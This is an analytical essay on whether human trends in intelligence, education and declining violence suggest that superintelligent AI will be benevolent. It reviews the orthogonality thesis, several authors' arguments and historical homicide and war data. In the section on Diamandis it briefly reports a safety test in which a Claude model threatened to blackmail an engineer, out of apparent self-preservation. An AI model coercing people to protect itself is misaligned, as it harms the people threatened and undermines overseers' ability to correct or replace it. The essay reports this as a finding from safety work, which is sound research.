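# Does human history suggest that smarter AI will be kinder? The evidence from intelligence, education and declining violence

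## What is the argument from human progress to benevolent AI?

The argument from human progress is one reason people give for expecting very intelligent AI to treat humans well. Over the past several centuries, societies built up knowledge, sent more of their children to school and, by many measures, became less violent. Today, people who score higher on intelligence tests commit fewer crimes on average. Proponents reason that if intelligence and education made humans gentler, they should do the same for a machine, and a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains) should be gentler than any human.

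The argument turns up more often as a remark than as a worked-out case. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, sums it up in two sentences and rejects it in a third. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts a version of it. Education has made humans better at reaching their goals, Aaronson writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but it has also made the goals themselves better, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. Written out as steps, the argument has four premises:

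1. Violence fell as societies grew more knowledgeable.
2. More intelligent and better-educated people are, on average, less violent and more cooperative.
3. Intelligence is a cause of this, and does not merely accompany it.
4. The same cause will operate in AI.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent.

Premises 1 to 3 are about humans, and historians, criminologists and economists can test them. Premise 4 is about machines, and it can be false even if the first three are true, because a cause that works in humans may depend on something machines lack. For example, exercise causes people to get stronger, as a randomised trial of a training programme would show, but riding a bicycle doesn't make the bicycle stronger. Exercise works through muscle, which rebuilds itself after strain, and a bicycle has no muscle.

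Intelligence could also reduce human violence through something that an AI lacks. In the encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Crime*, Wright describes what is probably the most widely accepted explanation of why people with lower intelligence scores commit more crime. They do worse at school, the failure frustrates them, and they lose the attachment to school that helps keep other children out of trouble. Social scientists call an intermediate cause like this a mediator. If this explanation is right, intelligence does reduce crime among humans, and premise 3 is true. But an AI doesn't go to school, so making it more intelligent wouldn't make it less violent in this way.

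The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. His reason is that developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect a reward the developers specify, and they can make it excellent at collecting almost any reward they choose.

### What "intelligence" and "benevolence" mean

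The meaning of "intelligence" tends to change between premise 2 and premise 4. In studies of humans, it means what IQ and similar tests measure. In *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, 1995), a task force of the American Psychological Association started from the observation that individuals differ in how well they understand complex ideas, learn from experience and reason. An IQ score records such differences by placing one person relative to other people, all of whom have human brains and nearly all of whom grew up in human families.

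AI theorists usually use "intelligence" in a different sense from psychologists. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They arrived at this after collecting more than 70 other definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their definition applies to any agent, living or not, whatever its goals. An agent that is very good at defrauding pensioners, and at many other things, counts as highly intelligent. So a finding that people with high IQ scores are less violent concerns intelligence in the psychologists' sense. Applying it to an AI that is intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense requires a further argument.

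Benevolence is a stable disposition to promote the welfare of others, including those who cannot reward or punish the agent. Much good conduct does not meet this definition. For example, a supplier who delivers on time because the customer might go elsewhere may well stop once the customer has no alternative. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) distinguish three ways greater intelligence might improve an agent's behaviour. It might show the agent that good behaviour serves its interests, produce a lasting benevolent disposition, or lead the agent to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each insufficient, or unlikely to operate in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers build for it.

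Self-interest can lead an agent to something like good character. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent that loses deals because nobody trusts it to keep its side of the bargain. Such an agent might do best to adopt promise-keeping as a goal in itself and let others verify that it has done so. It would then be sincerely reliable, but it would still owe nothing to anyone it had made no promise to, and it might see no reason to make promises to the powerless.

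The absence of violence is a weaker condition still. Two hostile states may stay at peace for decades because each fears the other's missiles. People can also cause harm without violence or ill will, as when a developer drains a marsh to build houses and kills the frogs living there. This matters for premise 1 because murder rates and war deaths measure violence, and they can fall because of better policing as well as because people care more about each other.

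### Individuals, groups and periods

The human evidence comes from three kinds of comparison. Criminologists often compare individuals, for example by checking the IQ scores of several thousand men against their police records. Other researchers compare groups, such as countries or American states, to see whether those with more schooling have fewer murders. Historians compare periods, such as the same region in 1400 and in 1900. The three kinds of comparison produce separate findings about intelligence and violence, and each finding can hold without the others.

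Researchers usually express such relations as a correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two things move together. It runs from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise in exact proportion). For IQ and crime among individuals, Wright gives a typical figure of about −0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, as Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meaningful Associations Redux*. Here that share is (−0.2)² = 0.04, or 4%, so the other 96% of the variation in how much crime people commit has no straight-line relation to IQ.

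A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only four percent of the variation in crime, but it looks much larger when expressed as a difference in crime rates. Imagine a population in which half the people have high IQ scores and half have low ones, and in which half commit a crime at some point. With that correlation, 60 of every 100 low scorers would commit a crime, against 40 of every 100 high scorers. The difference would matter to an insurer, but knowing a particular stranger's IQ would help little in deciding whether to trust them.

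A correlation between groups is a different matter, and it can mislead badly about individuals. Take three invented towns with three residents each:

| Town | Years of schooling | Average | Fights in ten years, same residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 10, 16 | 10 | 2, 5, 8 | 5 |
| B | 5, 11, 17 | 11 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 |
| C | 6, 12, 18 | 12 | 0, 3, 6 | 3 |

The town averages for schooling and fighting have a perfect negative correlation (−1), so the more schooling a town has, the less its people fight. Yet in every town the residents with the most schooling fight the most, and across all nine people the correlation is about +0.88. Perhaps the richer towns pay for both longer schooling and more constables, who break up the fights. Inferring from the averages that schooling makes a person peaceful would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how individuals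 behave from a relation found only between groups or periods. The arithmetic would be the same if the three towns were three centuries.

Real data can behave like this too. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the standard demonstration, using the 1930 United States census. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a correlation of +0.118 among individuals. Among the 48 states the correlation was −0.526, meaning that states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. That can happen if immigrants settle mainly where the native-born already read well. When Robinson merged the states into nine large regions, the correlation strengthened to −0.619. Coarser groups tend to give stronger correlations, which is a reason for caution about any striking curve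 with only a handful of centuries as data points.

Even in a sound comparison between individuals, a relation found between people need not hold within one person over time. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give the example of alcohol. People who had higher IQs as children drink more as adults, but drinking does not make a person more intelligent. They advise researchers to name the mechanism they have in mind, decide at which level it operates, and check that the data come from that level. The argument about AI needs a mechanism that works within a single mind, so that making the mind more intelligent makes it care more about others. Neither a falling murder rate nor a difference between two groups of people who took the same test shows that this happens.

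### Must, probably, or a little likelier

People attracted to the argument draw different conclusions from it. The strongest is that a superintelligence must be benevolent. Human statistics could never establish this, since a correlation of −0.2 is compatible with many intelligent criminals, and Aaronson himself lists some gifted physicists who sided with the Nazis. Establishing it would require an argument about what intelligence necessarily involves. A weaker conclusion is that a superintelligence is likely to be benevolent. This would require a large effect of intelligence in humans and good grounds for believing premise 4.

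The weakest conclusion, that benevolence is somewhat likelier than one would otherwise think, requires much less support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a benevolent superintelligence a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. They judge the human record to be 1.5 times as probable if superintelligence will be benevolent as if it will not. The odds rise to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. This person only has to think that premise 4 might be true. But they still see a 73% chance that superintelligence will not be benevolent, so they have almost as much reason to worry as before.

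Critics usually reply with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012. It states that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's sense. One of his examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. For instance, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself.

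The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. An adult two metres tall can weigh 50 kilograms, but tall people are usually heavier than short ones. Similarly, a superintelligent grain-counter could be possible whether most superintelligences turned out kind or hardly any did. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of a narrower version of the thesis, also argues about which agents can exist. Readers often think the thesis claims more than this. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes this to the word "orthogonal", which many people understand to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll its author ran, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded version of the poll, 10 of 13 picked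 answers about possibility.

Yampolskiy offers the orthogonality thesis as a direct demonstration that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. The thesis does answer the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent, but it does not refute the two weaker claims. Dung, who defends the thesis, grants that it is strictly compatible with a superintelligence being very likely, though not certain, to have morally appropriate goals. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he denies that this would happen without some effort to separate intelligence from goals. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality. A pessimist cannot infer from Bostrom's thesis alone that AI will almost certainly be hostile. That prediction also needs evidence about how developers build these systems and what goals the systems end up with.

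## Who has used human evidence to predict how AI will behave?

Writers who use human evidence to predict how AI will behave have drawn on very different groups of people, from gifted schoolchildren to the physicists of the Second World War. A few conclude that a superintelligence must be good, and others only that it probably will be. Some famous optimists cite the decline of violence but never use it to predict an AI's own motives.

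### Claims that superintelligence must be good

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who now warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, recalls that when he was young he believed a superintelligence would be moral, a view he later gave up. When someone asked how he knew this, and said that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took it for denial. He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, so he thought intelligence plainly had a great deal to do with ethics, and that anyone who doubted it should try explaining the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality".

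In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. A chimpanzee can't follow this reasoning. A person who can follow it may see why cooperation is worth arranging, but can also see that defecting earns more points in a single round. It takes intelligence to understand some moral problems and to commit some crimes. For example, a person must be good with figures to audit a charity's accounts or to embezzle from it for long.

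The young Yudkowsky also cited himself as evidence. But he already wanted to help people, and had written that the strong exist to serve the weak. His intelligence helped him work out what that required, but this doesn't show that it made him want to help. Yudkowsky later said he had been in a "happy death spiral", in which his enthusiasm for intelligence led him to accept pleasant falsehoods about it.

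One reader replied to the essay by imagining a cow that reaches the same conclusion just as a slaughterhouse bolt enters its brain. Another explained that the cow wrongly assumes a greater intelligence will serve the cow's goals, when humans have goals of their own. Yudkowsky had long abandoned the belief by then, but he still thought the cow was a poor, superficial analogy, the kind that had led him to ignore critics when he was young.

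Mark Waser, another AI researcher, relied on evolution and history. According to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), he argued in 2008 that Friendly AI (Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit) is essentially inevitable, because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. He also argued that cooperating makes better economic sense than not cooperating.

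In his forum post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, Waser writes that evolution and history show cooperation and ethics to be "stable attractors", meaning states that a system tends to settle into. He adds that his scheme widens the circle of moral concern in the direction humanity already seems to be heading. The goals he proposes for an AI are to recognise that it is a social being and to behave ethically so that others will help it, leave it alone and let it achieve its own ends.

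An AI that is ethical for these reasons is not benevolent, because its good conduct depends on what others can do for it or to it. Waser's marble analogy also depends on a bowl that keeps returning the marble to the same place. For humans, the bowl may be their need for one another, which they have always had as social animals and which may keep returning them to cooperation. Waser's post concludes that an AI would be friendly if programmers built these goals into it. This is a design proposal, and it doesn't rule out an AI of another design turning out badly.

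History can also support the opposite prediction. Goertzel and Pitt report that Hugo de Garis, another writer on AI, thinks a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not worry about human benefit, and that he compares this to how humans exploit less intelligent systems. Waser and de Garis both generalise from the human past, but Waser looks at how people treat those they deal with as partners, while de Garis looks at how people treat beings that can't bargain with them.

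Waser titled a 2011 paper *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*, apparently in answer to Fox and Shulman's *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*. The forum post *Intelligence vs. Wisdom* distinguishes intelligence from wisdom by the goals a mind pursues. It describes an intelligent mind as having a few goals that someone specified in advance, and a wise mind as pursuing goals as numerous and diverse as it can imagine, without regarding any of them as its own. A mind that promotes everybody's goals is benevolent more or less by definition, so Fox and Shulman can accept that wisdom implies benevolence and still ask why a highly intelligent AI would be wise.

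Waser later put more weight on design. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, he warns that a machine with a self could threaten humanity's existence if its makers lack a good blueprint. He considers giving such a machine moral emotions that it can't alter, just as humans can't alter theirs.

### Gifted children and GPT-4

The most sweeping recent claim comes from Alan Thompson, an AI consultant who previously worked with child prodigies and chaired a committee for gifted families at Mensa, the high-IQ society. In *Solace* (2025), he argues that intelligence and goodness are inseparable and that nobody needs to fear superintelligence. He allows for rare human exceptions but says every available measurement shows greater intelligence bringing greater good.

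Thompson's human evidence comes mostly from studies of children with very high IQs. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman followed more than 1,500 of them and found that at nine they scored about as well as ordinary fourteen-year-olds on tests of trustworthiness and moral stability. Thompson adds that they grew up to have low crime rates. Other researchers described exceptionally gifted children who defended classmates from teasing or rescued injured animals. But a high childhood IQ partly reflects early development, so a nine-year-old who is five years ahead may just reach the usual adult standard sooner. Children whose parents have their IQs tested may also come from unusually attentive homes.

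Thompson connects these children to AI through the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test of moral reasoning. It presents dilemmas and asks which considerations matter most in deciding them. People score higher the more weight they give to general principles, as opposed to self-interest or existing rules. Miraca Gross, an Australian researcher, had given the test to gifted children, and a team at Microsoft gave it to OpenAI's GPT models in 2023. Thompson puts the results side by side:

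| Who took the test | IQ | Moral reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 155 (estimate) | 55.68 |
| Jonathon, a gifted child | 170 | 50 |
| Fred, a gifted child | 163 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 (from Thompson's compilation of AI tests) | 47.41 |
| University students, average | 115 (estimate) | 44.1 |
| GPT-3 | 115 (estimate) | 29.84 |
| High-school students, average | 100 (estimate) | 28.7 |

The evidence on the exceptionally gifted comes from two boys. Even if we accept their scores, most of the difference between people appears lower on the IQ scale. University students score 15.4 points above high-school students, and their IQ is an estimated 15 points higher. Jonathon, one of the two boys, has an IQ 55 points above the university students' but scores only 5.9 points more. University students are also older and have had more schooling than high-school students, and either difference could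 explain the larger gap.

The models fit the pattern less well than they first appear to. GPT-3 has the same estimated IQ as the university students, but its moral score is 14 points lower. GPT-4 outscores Jonathon, though its estimated IQ is 15 points lower. These IQ figures are doubtful anyway, because a language model may be brilliant with vocabulary and poor at something a child finds easy. The moral scores may not be comparable either. Thompson notes that GPT-3 did no better than chance, yet it scored slightly above the high-school average. Presumably the teenagers were not choosing at random, so a score of about 29 seems to mean different things for students and models.

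The test also measures reasoning rather than conduct. A student who writes the best essay in an ethics class may still cheat in the exam. This is a particular problem with language models, which learn from human writing and can identify a principled consideration without it affecting what they do. Thompson's partial answer is that the Microsoft team added new dilemmas, such as one in which a vegetarian community in India asks a schoolteacher to hide that he eats meat, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers. But they could still have learned what a principled answer generally looks like.

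Thompson says that ethical reasoning emerges naturally as models grow. But he also says Anthropic trained its Claude models on a "constitution" with principles from sources such as the UN's declaration of human rights. When developers make each new model larger and also train it harder to behave well, a rising score can't show that size alone caused the improvement.

Thompson discusses one human exception at length, Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician with an IQ of 167 who killed people with letter bombs. He blames a traumatic week in hospital when Kaczynski was nine months old, and reasons that language models are likely to remain kind because they don't suffer as humans do. But if a week in hospital can turn a brilliant child into a murderer, then kindness depends on how a mind develops as well as on how intelligent it is, and an AI that avoids such trauma also develops without affectionate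 parents.

### Claims that it probably will be

Aaronson bases his view of AI on his belief that education makes people morally better. If intelligence and goals were independent in practice, he argues, education would only help people get what they already wanted, and it would be better to keep anyone with bad values ignorant. He therefore rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, though he grants that the world would be better off if A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's nuclear programme, had never learned to build a bomb.

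Aaronson's reasoning is sound for humans. If education generally improves people's goals, then intelligence and goals are not independent in people. But someone can accept this and still think, as Dung does, that they are independent in AI. Aaronson's argument therefore rules out the claim that intelligence and goals are independent in every kind of mind, but not the narrower claim about AI that his opponents need.

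Aaronson offers the Second World War as a test of orthogonality on the scale of a civilisation. He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the cleverer people, whereas most professors who backed the Nazis were second-rate. This is weak evidence that intelligence makes people good. Several of the physicists on his list, such as Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe, left Germany after the Nazis began persecuting Jews, and anyone in danger from a government has reason to leave, whatever their moral character. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had gifted physicists of its own.

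Aaronson claims much less than Thompson, since he accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible. He gives a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, but he doesn't derive the figure from the history of education. He says his answer is partly emotional, because being asked to fear a mind for being alien and clever reminds him of the bullies who tormented clever children at school.

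Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who runs prize competitions for new technology, also does not claim certainty in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026). He takes most of his evidence from tests of AI models, but one of his supporting arguments draws on the wider history of life. He calls cooperation "the Nash equilibrium of high intelligence" and says that game theory and four billion years of evolution both support this.

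A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, since a player can move from mutual cooperation's 3 points to 5 by defecting. If the same two players meet again and again, cooperation can become an equilibrium, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. But permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because neither player gains by cooperating with someone who never will. Game theory doesn't imply that more intelligent players must reach the cooperative equilibrium. Evolution doesn't always favor cooperation either, since it has produced parasites such as tapeworms as well as cooperative species such as honeybees.

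Diamandis has a better argument in his reply to the orthogonality thesis. He writes that real AI systems are not random draws from all possible minds, because developers train them on human language and stories and refine them with human feedback. Unlike Yudkowsky's chimpanzee and Aaronson's physicist examples, this gives a reason why something true of humans might carry over to machines. A model that learns from human writing might pick up human concern for others along with human knowledge.

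But then the cause would be human culture, with intelligence as the means of absorbing it, and culture can also teach bad habits. Diamandis himself cites a safety test in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Diamandis says that fixing it took deliberate training and that Claude did not become safe by growing larger. His evidence is mainly about whether more intelligent systems are easier to make safe. They could be easier to make safe even if they would be dangerous without such training.

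### Human progress without kinder machines

Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and inventor, has drawn reassurance about AI from the historical decline in violence, but he does not support the argument that smarter AI will be kinder. In a 2014 essay for *Time*, he answered warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and took comfort from *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book on the subject. Kurzweil cites figures from the book showing that over six centuries the rate of death in war has fallen by a factor of hundreds, and murders by a factor of tens.

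But Kurzweil is writing about people here. He expects billions of them to have AI, and foresees conflicts among human groups that all use it. If people keep becoming less violent, they may use AI less violently too. He says the most important way to keep AI safe is to improve human government and social institutions. His argument gives some reason to hope that people won't use AI against each other. It gives no reason to think that an AI with its own goals would be kind, and Kurzweil doesn't claim that it does.

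Pinker credits the growing use of reason with part of the decline in violence, but his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) treats an AI's goals as separate from its intelligence. He argues that human reasoning comes with a desire to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, and he sees no reason why a machine should share that desire.

Pinker uses this separation of goals from intelligence to dismiss the fear that an intelligent machine would want to enslave people, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that such a machine would want to help them.

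Pinker's two positions are compatible if reason lowers human violence by working on motives that people already have. A farmer who hates being robbed and feels some sympathy for his neighbours may reason that they hate being robbed too, that he has no special claim to be spared, and that everyone would be better off under a law against robbery. Without his sympathy and his need to live among other people, the same reasoning might only make him a more careful robber. On this reading, Pinker can credit reason with much of human progress and still expect nothing in particular from an AI until he knows what it wants.

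One passage in Pinker's essay is harder to reconcile with the separation. Some people fear that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town to do it. Pinker replies that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an addition to intelligence, because "it *is* intelligence". He says the same about working out what a speaker means. But a system can only balance the goals it has, and if keeping the townspeople alive isn't one of them, drowning them creates no conflict. It might also understand what the engineers meant and have no inclination to do it. Pinker's reply works only if the designers have already given the system a goal such as carrying out people's intentions.

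He does expect designers to be careful. He argues that engineers test technology before they hand control to it, and safety rules helped cut deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% from their twentieth-century peaks. He bases his confidence about AI on this record of human caution.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong had made the same distinction in 2012, in a thread titled *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*. The thread discussed an analysis of prisoner's dilemma experiments in which students at universities with higher admission-test scores cooperated more. The contributor wrote that the result had no implications for Friendly AI or intelligent aliens, since neither has human motivations. That conclusion is a little too strong unless intelligence makes people cooperate only through motives peculiar to humans. If there is some chance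 that it also works another way, such as by helping them understand the benefits of cooperation, the finding deserves a little weight.

### What the public assumes

Few people have read any of these authors, but many seem to make the same inference. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered experiments with about 3,900 people in Britain. In one, 695 participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom or the AI extremely high in intelligence, and others read that the rating was very low. Participants who read about high intelligence expected the man or machine to be more moral. Leaving aside the difference between Tom and the AI, the level of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in their answers.

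In another experiment, 739 people rated either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI before and after a sudden improvement. When the improvement was in intelligence, Tom took a pill that made him superhumanly clever, while OmegaAI benefited from a breakthrough in machine learning. Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1. People apparently infer a larger moral improvement from increased intelligence in an AI than in a human, although the evidence on how intelligence relates to morality comes from humans.

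"Moral" could just mean good at understanding morality, which an intelligent machine might well be. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing the norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals of any kind, which is close to how AI theorists use the word. Ratings of moral motivation still rose after the boost in intelligence, by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The researchers asked another 365 people directly how much the boost would change each trait, and these people expected moral motivation to rise about as much for Tom as for the AI.

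These experiments measure what people believe about imaginary characters, so they can't show whether intelligent AI will be moral. Participants also knew very little about the characters, so a single impressive fact may have influenced their moral judgments more than it would in ordinary life. Myers and Everett doubt that participants were just assuming that a character with one good trait had others, because the effects differed between traits and between Tom and the AI.

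The inference could be roughly right about the AI systems people use today. Myers and Everett acknowledge evidence that more capable models match human moral judgements more closely, and they attribute this largely to safety training. They worry that people who credit the models' intelligence instead will see less need for that training.

People expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral, but this did not reliably make them feel safer. Greater intelligence left the perceived danger from AI unchanged in some of the experiments, lowered it slightly in another and raised it in several. In the last experiment, people expected the boost in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Holding both beliefs is reasonable, because an AI that will probably mean well could still do enormous damage if it doesn't.

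## Has violence declined?

The argument from human progress assumes that violence fell as societies grew more knowledgeable. Whether it did depends on the kind of violence. European homicide records go back more than 700 years, and most of them show a decline. Records of war deaths are fairly good for the past two centuries, but statisticians disagree about how to interpret them, because one enormous war can outweigh all the others. For people who lived without a state, researchers have little evidence beyond old bones and the memories of the groups that anthropologists visited.

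### Homicide

In 1278, royal judges came to London and asked about every killing since the last such visit, 25 years earlier. Their clerks recorded 145. If London had about 40,000 inhabitants, that is around 15 killings a year per 100,000 people.

In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, the criminologist Eisner (2003) collected about 390 estimates of homicide rates from more than 90 publications. For the earlier centuries, historians count killings in coroners' inquests, court records and towns' lists of banished people, then divide by an estimate of the population. For most countries, national statistics are available from the second half of the nineteenth century. Eisner's average for Europe is 32 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth, 2.6 in the nineteenth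 and 1.4 in the twentieth.

The decline came at different times in different places:

| Homicides per 100,000 people a year | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | no estimate | 56* |
| 15th century | no estimate | 46 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 32* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
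| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

*Fewer than five local estimates.

Gaps in the old records probably make the decline in homicide look smaller than it was. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten led to a suspect appearing in court, so historians who rely on court cases miss many of the early killings but few of the later ones. But a change of source can make rates appear to fall when they didn't. German homicide rates seem to fall sharply in the early fifteenth century, when towns stopped banishing suspects without trial and historians have to switch from lists of the banished to court proceedings.

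Better medicine could also lower the homicide rate without people becoming less violent. A stab wound that would have killed a man in 1400 might put him in hospital for a week today. Eisner estimates the size of this effect from how long victims used to survive. In New York in the mid-nineteenth century, about a quarter died at once and another quarter within a day. Modern doctors could probably save most of the remaining half and some of those who died within the day. Medicine might therefore have cut the homicide rate by half or a little more, but the rate fell by a factor of between 10 and 50. Most of that fall also came before the late nineteenth century, and until then doctors could do little for the wounded.

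*Hard numbers*, a reassessment of the evidence for the decline, points out that the method assumes authorities recorded killings much more consistently than other violence. Eisner's best defence is that several hundred estimates from very different sources form a coherent pattern. There is also some evidence that killings are a fair guide to other serious violence, since recorded assaults rose and fell along with homicides in several Swedish cities in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

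The long decline in Western European homicide ended around 1950, when the rate reached its lowest known level, about 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000. It then rose until the early 1990s, even though surgeons were getting better at saving the wounded. Recorded assaults and robberies rose much faster. *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner's study of the increase between 1960 and 1990, attributes both the long decline and the later rise mainly to changes in how often men attacked each other in public places. Schooling expanded a great deal in those decades, so more schooling is not enough to make homicide fall.

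According to Eisner, violence was common in every social class in the Middle Ages and became concentrated among the poor only as overall violence fell and the elites gave it up. This matters for any argument based on who commits crimes today, because the concentration among the poor may be only a few centuries old.

Our World in Data's *Homicide rates over the long term* extends a later version of Eisner's series to 2023, using death certificates. Western European countries now have about 1 homicide per 100,000 people, according to HumanProgress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*.

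Most people live outside Europe, though. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, in its 2023 global study, estimated 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. The rate was 2.2 in Europe and 15 in the Americas. The rate in the Americas was about the same as London's in 1278, although nearly all adults in the Americas can now read. Historians have found large declines in some places outside Europe. Among European colonists in New England, for example, the rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637 to about 1 at the end of the eighteenth century. But most of Asia and Africa has no series of homicide rates nearly as long as Europe's, so nobody knows how the world's rate has changed since the Middle Ages.

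### Societies without states

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker begins his history of violence long before the Middle Ages, with people who had no government. He reports that about 15% of the people buried at 21 archaeological sites had died violently. For stateless societies described by anthropologists or historians, he gives an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year, many times the homicide rate of medieval Europe.

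The archaeological figures come from skeletons. Researchers look for arrowheads lodged in bone, skull fractures that never healed and forearm fractures typical of warding off a blow. They divide the number of apparent victims by the number of skeletons. They will miss anyone who died of a stomach wound that touched no bone, and they may count people who died in falls.

The result is a share of deaths, not a yearly rate. To convert it to a yearly rate, researchers need to know the overall death rate. If 3% of a population died each year and 15% of those deaths were violent, the yearly violent death rate would be 0.03 × 0.15, or 450 per 100,000 people. Halving the assumed overall death rate would halve that figure.

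Anthropologists who study living groups can estimate the yearly rate directly by asking older people how each of their relatives died and counting the killings. Richard Lee did this among the !Kung of the Kalahari and found 22 killings over about 50 years in a population of around 1,500, or 29 per 100,000 people a year. That is close to Eisner's average for thirteenth- and fourteenth-century Europe and far below 524. The group is so small, however, that 11 more killings over the same period would have raised the rate to 44.

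The main objection is that the samples are unrepresentative of prehistory as a whole. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that Pinker's archaeological list brings together burial sites known for unusual violence, such as Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers massacred several hundred villagers in the fourteenth century. In a made-up example, if 2% of deaths were violent in 90 of every 100 ancient cemeteries and 30% were violent in the other 10, the true average would be 4.8%. But archaeologists write more about massacre sites than about ordinary ones, and someone who collected only the ten most violent cases would report 30%.

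Living groups are also a selected sample. Anthropologists usually arrived after traders, settlers or soldiers had brought guns and disease and pushed people off their land, any of which could start new wars. Some of the violent deaths recorded among the Aché of Paraguay were shootings by Paraguayans. Contact could also reduce violence, if colonial police stopped feuds. Today's hunter-gatherers may therefore be a poor guide to how people lived 10,000 years ago, and it's hard to say whether relying on them leads us to overestimate or underestimate past violence.

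### War: deaths per person or total deaths

Pinker measures the severity of a war by dividing its death toll by the world's population at the time. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives a figure of about 73 million deaths for the Second World War, or 3.2% of the 2.3 billion people then alive. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people when the world had only 240 million, or 5.4%. The rebellion would therefore rank as more severe by Pinker's measure, even though the Second World War killed more than five times as many people.

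The estimate of 13 million may itself be far too high. Historians long relied on a drop in the Chinese tax census, but the count may have fallen partly because the empire had lost its tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be a tenth as large.

Someone choosing which century to be born in should look at deaths per person, since that is closer to the risk they would face. But each death is as bad for the victim however many other people are alive, so total deaths are a better measure of how much harm war does. Cirillo and Taleb share the objection of the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with a decrease that is only relative to population.

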